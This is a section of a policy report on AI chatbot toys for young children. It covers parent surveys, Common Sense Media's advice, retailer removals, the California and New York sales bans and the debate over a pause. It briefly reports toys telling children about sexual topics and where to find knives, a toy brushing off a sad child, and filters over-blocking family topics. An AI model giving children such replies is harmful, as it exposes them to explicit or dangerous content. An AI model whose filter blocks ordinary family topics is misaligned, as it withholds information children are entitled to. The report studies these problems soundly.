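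Parents of small children also have few chances to correct a bad reply. They may be in another room when the toy gives it, and a three-year-old may not realise that the toy has malfunctioned and may never mention it. If the company presents the toy as a friend, the child has more reason to take what it says seriously.

### Surveys and interviews

Parents disagree about which replies are unsuitable. *SkillBot* (2021) examined voice apps, called skills, from the children's section of Amazon's Alexa store. The researchers ran 31,966 automated conversations with 3,434 skills and judged that eight skills, or 0.2%, had inappropriate content, including one that told children how long a pig's orgasm lasts.

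They then showed conversations to 232 American parents who used Alexa and had children under 13. Of these parents, 42.7% would have been uncomfortable with their own child hearing the inappropriate conversations, compared with 5.6% for the harmless ones. But when asked whether Alexa should allow the inappropriate conversations, 44.2% said no and 41.6% said yes. Some who said yes may have been thinking of adult users, since only 27.4% believed that these skills were meant for families and children. One parent objected to jokes about poop, and another wrote that talking to children about orgasms "would be grounds for legal action".

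A more recent, nationally representative poll on AI toys for Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged 0 to 8 from December 1 to 8, 2025, according to SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children*. Nearly half had bought or considered buying an AI toy. Yet 74% were concerned that such a toy might say something inappropriate and 83% about data collection, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Many parents evidently consider buying these toys despite their worries, perhaps because 70% thought it very or extremely important that a toy help their child learn. Only 22% wanted it to be a companion, and 56% explicitly did not.

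Among parents whose children used AI toys, 4% said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% were unsure. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report, because it rated 27% of replies unsuitable in its own tests. But the 27% is a share of replies rather than of parents, and it includes replies to questions that testers chose to probe sensitive subjects. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, a parent who overheard just ten would have a 96% chance of hearing at least one. Either ordinary play produces far fewer such replies or parents apply a looser standard. The 33% is more worrying, because it means many parents do not know what the toy has said.

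Some parents' objections have nothing to do with offensive replies. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15. Parents liked the idea that AI could play a character and respond to a child, but the same abilities made them worry about emotional attachment and lost imagination. They wanted technical safeguards and parental controls, but they also wanted the AI's role in play to be appropriate. Ten interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that some parents would reject a toy even if its filter were perfect.

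There is less research on children themselves. Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched 14 young children play with an AI toy, as Hinduja (2026) describes in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. A parent might find that reply less acceptable than a swear word.

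*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) notes that people are more inclined to treat a device as human when it shows empathy, humour or encouragement. This may make a toy's mistakes more hurtful. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that children test conversational AI and judge its answers rather than simply believing everything. Its review adds that researchers know less about what happens when children can choose a familiar toy's character.

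### Common Sense Media's advice

On January 22, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 and under, and to use extreme caution before buying one for children aged 6 to 12. It cited unsuitable replies, emotional attachment, data collection and unreliable performance. It was strictest about the youngest children because they cannot reliably distinguish AI from a real person.

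An output filter would address only unsuitable replies. Common Sense Media says better-designed toys could in theory help children develop if they avoided fostering dependence and were open about what AI is.

The evidence for these reasons varies. Testers observed the unsuitable replies and recognition errors directly. They also identified features that encourage attachment, such as remembering earlier conversations, but testing three toys cannot show how often children become dependent on the toys. The advice still seems sensible for the youngest children, because the benefits are also unproven and ordinary toys are easy to find.

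The assessment recommends that parents who buy an AI toy anyway supervise its use, set time limits and turn off constant listening. Curio responded that it supports clearer industry standards, including independent evaluation, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

### How retailers responded

Retailers at first withdrew individual toys after someone had exposed problems with them. When NBC News asked about the Contixo cat in November 2026, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores, Tangermann reported on November 17. Amazon did not respond and was still selling it. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then pulled toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). These included the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny, according to *Major retailers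 pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026).

On November 23, more than 155 child-advocacy groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys altogether. Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, lists their demands:

- Immediately take down listings for chatbot toys that are aimed at under-16s or that under-16s would probably use.
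- Keep these toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's development and privacy.
- Stop advertising chatbots to children as friends or emotional companions, and correct contradictory age labels.
- Warn customers who have already bought such toys, and offer refunds.

The demand about age labels arose because many listings said "for kids 3+" in the title but gave an age range of 16 to 18 in their settings. Parents could not tell from such a listing which age, if any, the maker had tested the toy for.

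By December 2, Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, which helped organise the letter. Giella reported that the brands included Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must be "pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements." Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that eBay had not done the same. Walmart said it blocks AI toys marketed to children unless the toys meet its certification requirements.

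Amazon's removals are weak evidence about any one toy's safety. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report found that Miko's platform had the most consistent safety guardrails, but Amazon removed Miko's products along with the toy panda that had listed hiding places for knives. Fairplay complained that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future. Unless Amazon publishes its criteria, parents cannot know whether approval means that someone tested a toy in long conversations or only checked its paperwork.

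### The two American bans

California and New York have passed temporary bans on selling toys with AI chatbots. California's law, SB 867, covers toys for children under 16, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). Some reports give the age as under 18, which was the limit in the original bill. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows the later amendment. Some of the confusion comes from *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, by the bill's author, Senator Padilla, which gives both ages.

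| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | September 10, 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
| Toys covered | Toys for children under 16 | Toys for children aged 12 and under |
| Ban begins | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| Ban ends | January 1, 2031 | Five years after it begins |
| Penalty | Same civil liability as for other companion chatbots | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

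Neither ban takes effect before Christmas 2026, so the retailers' decisions mattered more. Both laws apply to making and selling toys, so a family that already owns one can keep it.

The California law covers toys with a "companion chatbot", meaning an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A toy that plays only prepared stories would probably fall outside this definition. The law exempts a voice-activated speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor produces output likely to cause an emotional response. A children's speaker that remembers its user and chats warmly might lose the exemption, but the ban would apply only if the speaker counted as a toy.

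An amendment also made it harder to avoid the law with an age label. The earlier version covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children's play, and the final version covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for it. So a seller who advertises a plush rabbit for three-year-olds probably could not escape the ban by listing it for ages 16 to 18.

New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) lets the attorney general go to court without proving that a toy has injured anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it at a toy shop in Harlem (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026).

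### Other rules for chatbots and toys

According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's October 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Operators must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI.

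In the autumn of 2026, California and New York adopted laws that apply to chatbots on phones and tablets, which the toy bans do not cover. California's law, passed in September, requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York's law, signed on October 28, prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when the user is under 18.

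No federal law sets a standard for what an AI toy may say to a child. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts how companies collect data from children under 13, so it could apply to a toy's recordings but not to its rude or explicit replies. In March 2026, Senators Gillibrand (2026) and Duckworth (2026) published a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, citing PIRG's evidence of COPPA violations and asking for fair marketing. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked toy makers what they do to prevent sexual and violent content, and Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* called on the makers to publish their answers. Members of Congress have also introduced a bill to ban AI chatbots in children's toys.

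The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A single crude reply would rarely meet that test. The EU's new toy safety regulation requires makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health, but it does not apply until August 2030.

Verghese reports that members of the UK House of Lords raised the issue in late October 2026 and that the government has consulted on toy safety and the duties of online marketplaces. J. Paul Wright of the campaign group Alliance 4 Children told Giella that the government already has the power to act but has not used it.

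### The dispute over a sales pause

Supporters of a pause argue that makers should have to show a toy is safe before children use it. The coalition says companies should not be able to wait until someone finds harm and then withdraw toys one at a time. It adds that a maker can change a toy's AI remotely after the sale. Children Now (2026), which sponsored SB 867, argues that existing toy regulations are outdated and that lawmakers need four years to modernise them.

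Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, replies that a ban prevents the research it is meant to allow time for. Researchers need to study toys in homes, because an afternoon in a laboratory cannot show how a year of ordinary use affects a child. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* supports enforceable standards, clear labels and testing with children rather than a ban.

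This objection has some merit, although the laws forbid neither research nor owning a toy. Researchers could study families who already have one, or work in other states. But fewer families will have one as time passes, and neither law provides for any research. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* says that an interagency task force would study the risks during the pause, but the bill's text does not create one. If nobody pays for studies, lawmakers could have little more evidence in 2031 than they have now.

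Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny works without a ban, because FoloToy repaired the Kumma bear within weeks of PIRG's first report. But the Alilo bunny gave PIRG explicit answers in both 2025 and 2026, and a maker that nobody can trace has even less reason to respond. Scrutiny can push a maker that cares about its reputation to fix a toy, but only after children have had the chance to hear the replies.

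Another objection to a ban is that it treats careful and careless companies alike, which Hinduja says removes the incentive to invest in safety. A company that hopes to sell toys after 2031 still has some reason to invest, though less than if a good test result would let it sell them sooner. A ban also ignores the chatbots that children reach through phones and tablets, often without a transcript for parents. That is a weak reason to leave toys alone, but a good reason to regulate those chatbots too, as both states have begun to do.

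Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban denies children potentially useful technology and discourages investment. The California Retailers Association also opposed the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. The National reported that PIRG itself accepts that chatbots could give children personalised help with learning, so a pause may have a downside even if today's toys teach badly.

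How hard it is to show that a toy is safe depends on the harm in question. To be 95% confident that a toy gives fewer than one unsuitable reply in 20,000, a tester would need about 60,000 independent replies without a failure. Automated conversations make that feasible, although the tester would have to repeat them whenever the model changes. Harm to a child's development is much harder to rule out, because researchers would have to spend years following children who use the toy. If regulators demand that proof before any sale, a temporary ban could become permanent by default.

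A better arrangement would require a toy's replies to pass independent tests before general sale, and let researchers study longer-term effects in a limited number of volunteer families. This would meet the coalition's strongest demand while still allowing researchers to collect the evidence. But it would require a regulator with money and expertise, and until one exists, a pause is easier to enforce.

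### Whose standards a filter applies

A toy's content filter reflects somebody's idea of what children should hear. In *Towards Usable Parental Control for Voice Assistants* (2023), one parent did not always agree with Amazon's definition of child-appropriate content and suggested that the company consult parents from different backgrounds. Without such consultation, a strict filter can impose one family's values on another, for example by blocking discussion of a religion or a relative's same-sex marriage. Some guard models flag mentions of transgender people unusually often, so a child with a transgender parent might be unable to talk with the device about their family.

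Strict filters can also withhold information that a child needs. A ten-year-old who gets her first period may ask a smart speaker why she is bleeding, and a filter for sexual content could block the answer. A child who is being sexually abused may need the correct names for body parts to explain what happened.

When a strict filter blocks an answer, parents can give it themselves, but an embarrassed or frightened child may never ask them. Makers could let families choose how a device handles religion, rude jokes or where babies come from. But no setting should allow sexual conversation with a child, or stop the device from directing a child in danger to someone who can help.

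Amazon's pre-approval rule gives one company a large say in what counts as acceptable. If Amazon published its criteria, parents who thought them too strict or too loose could at least object.
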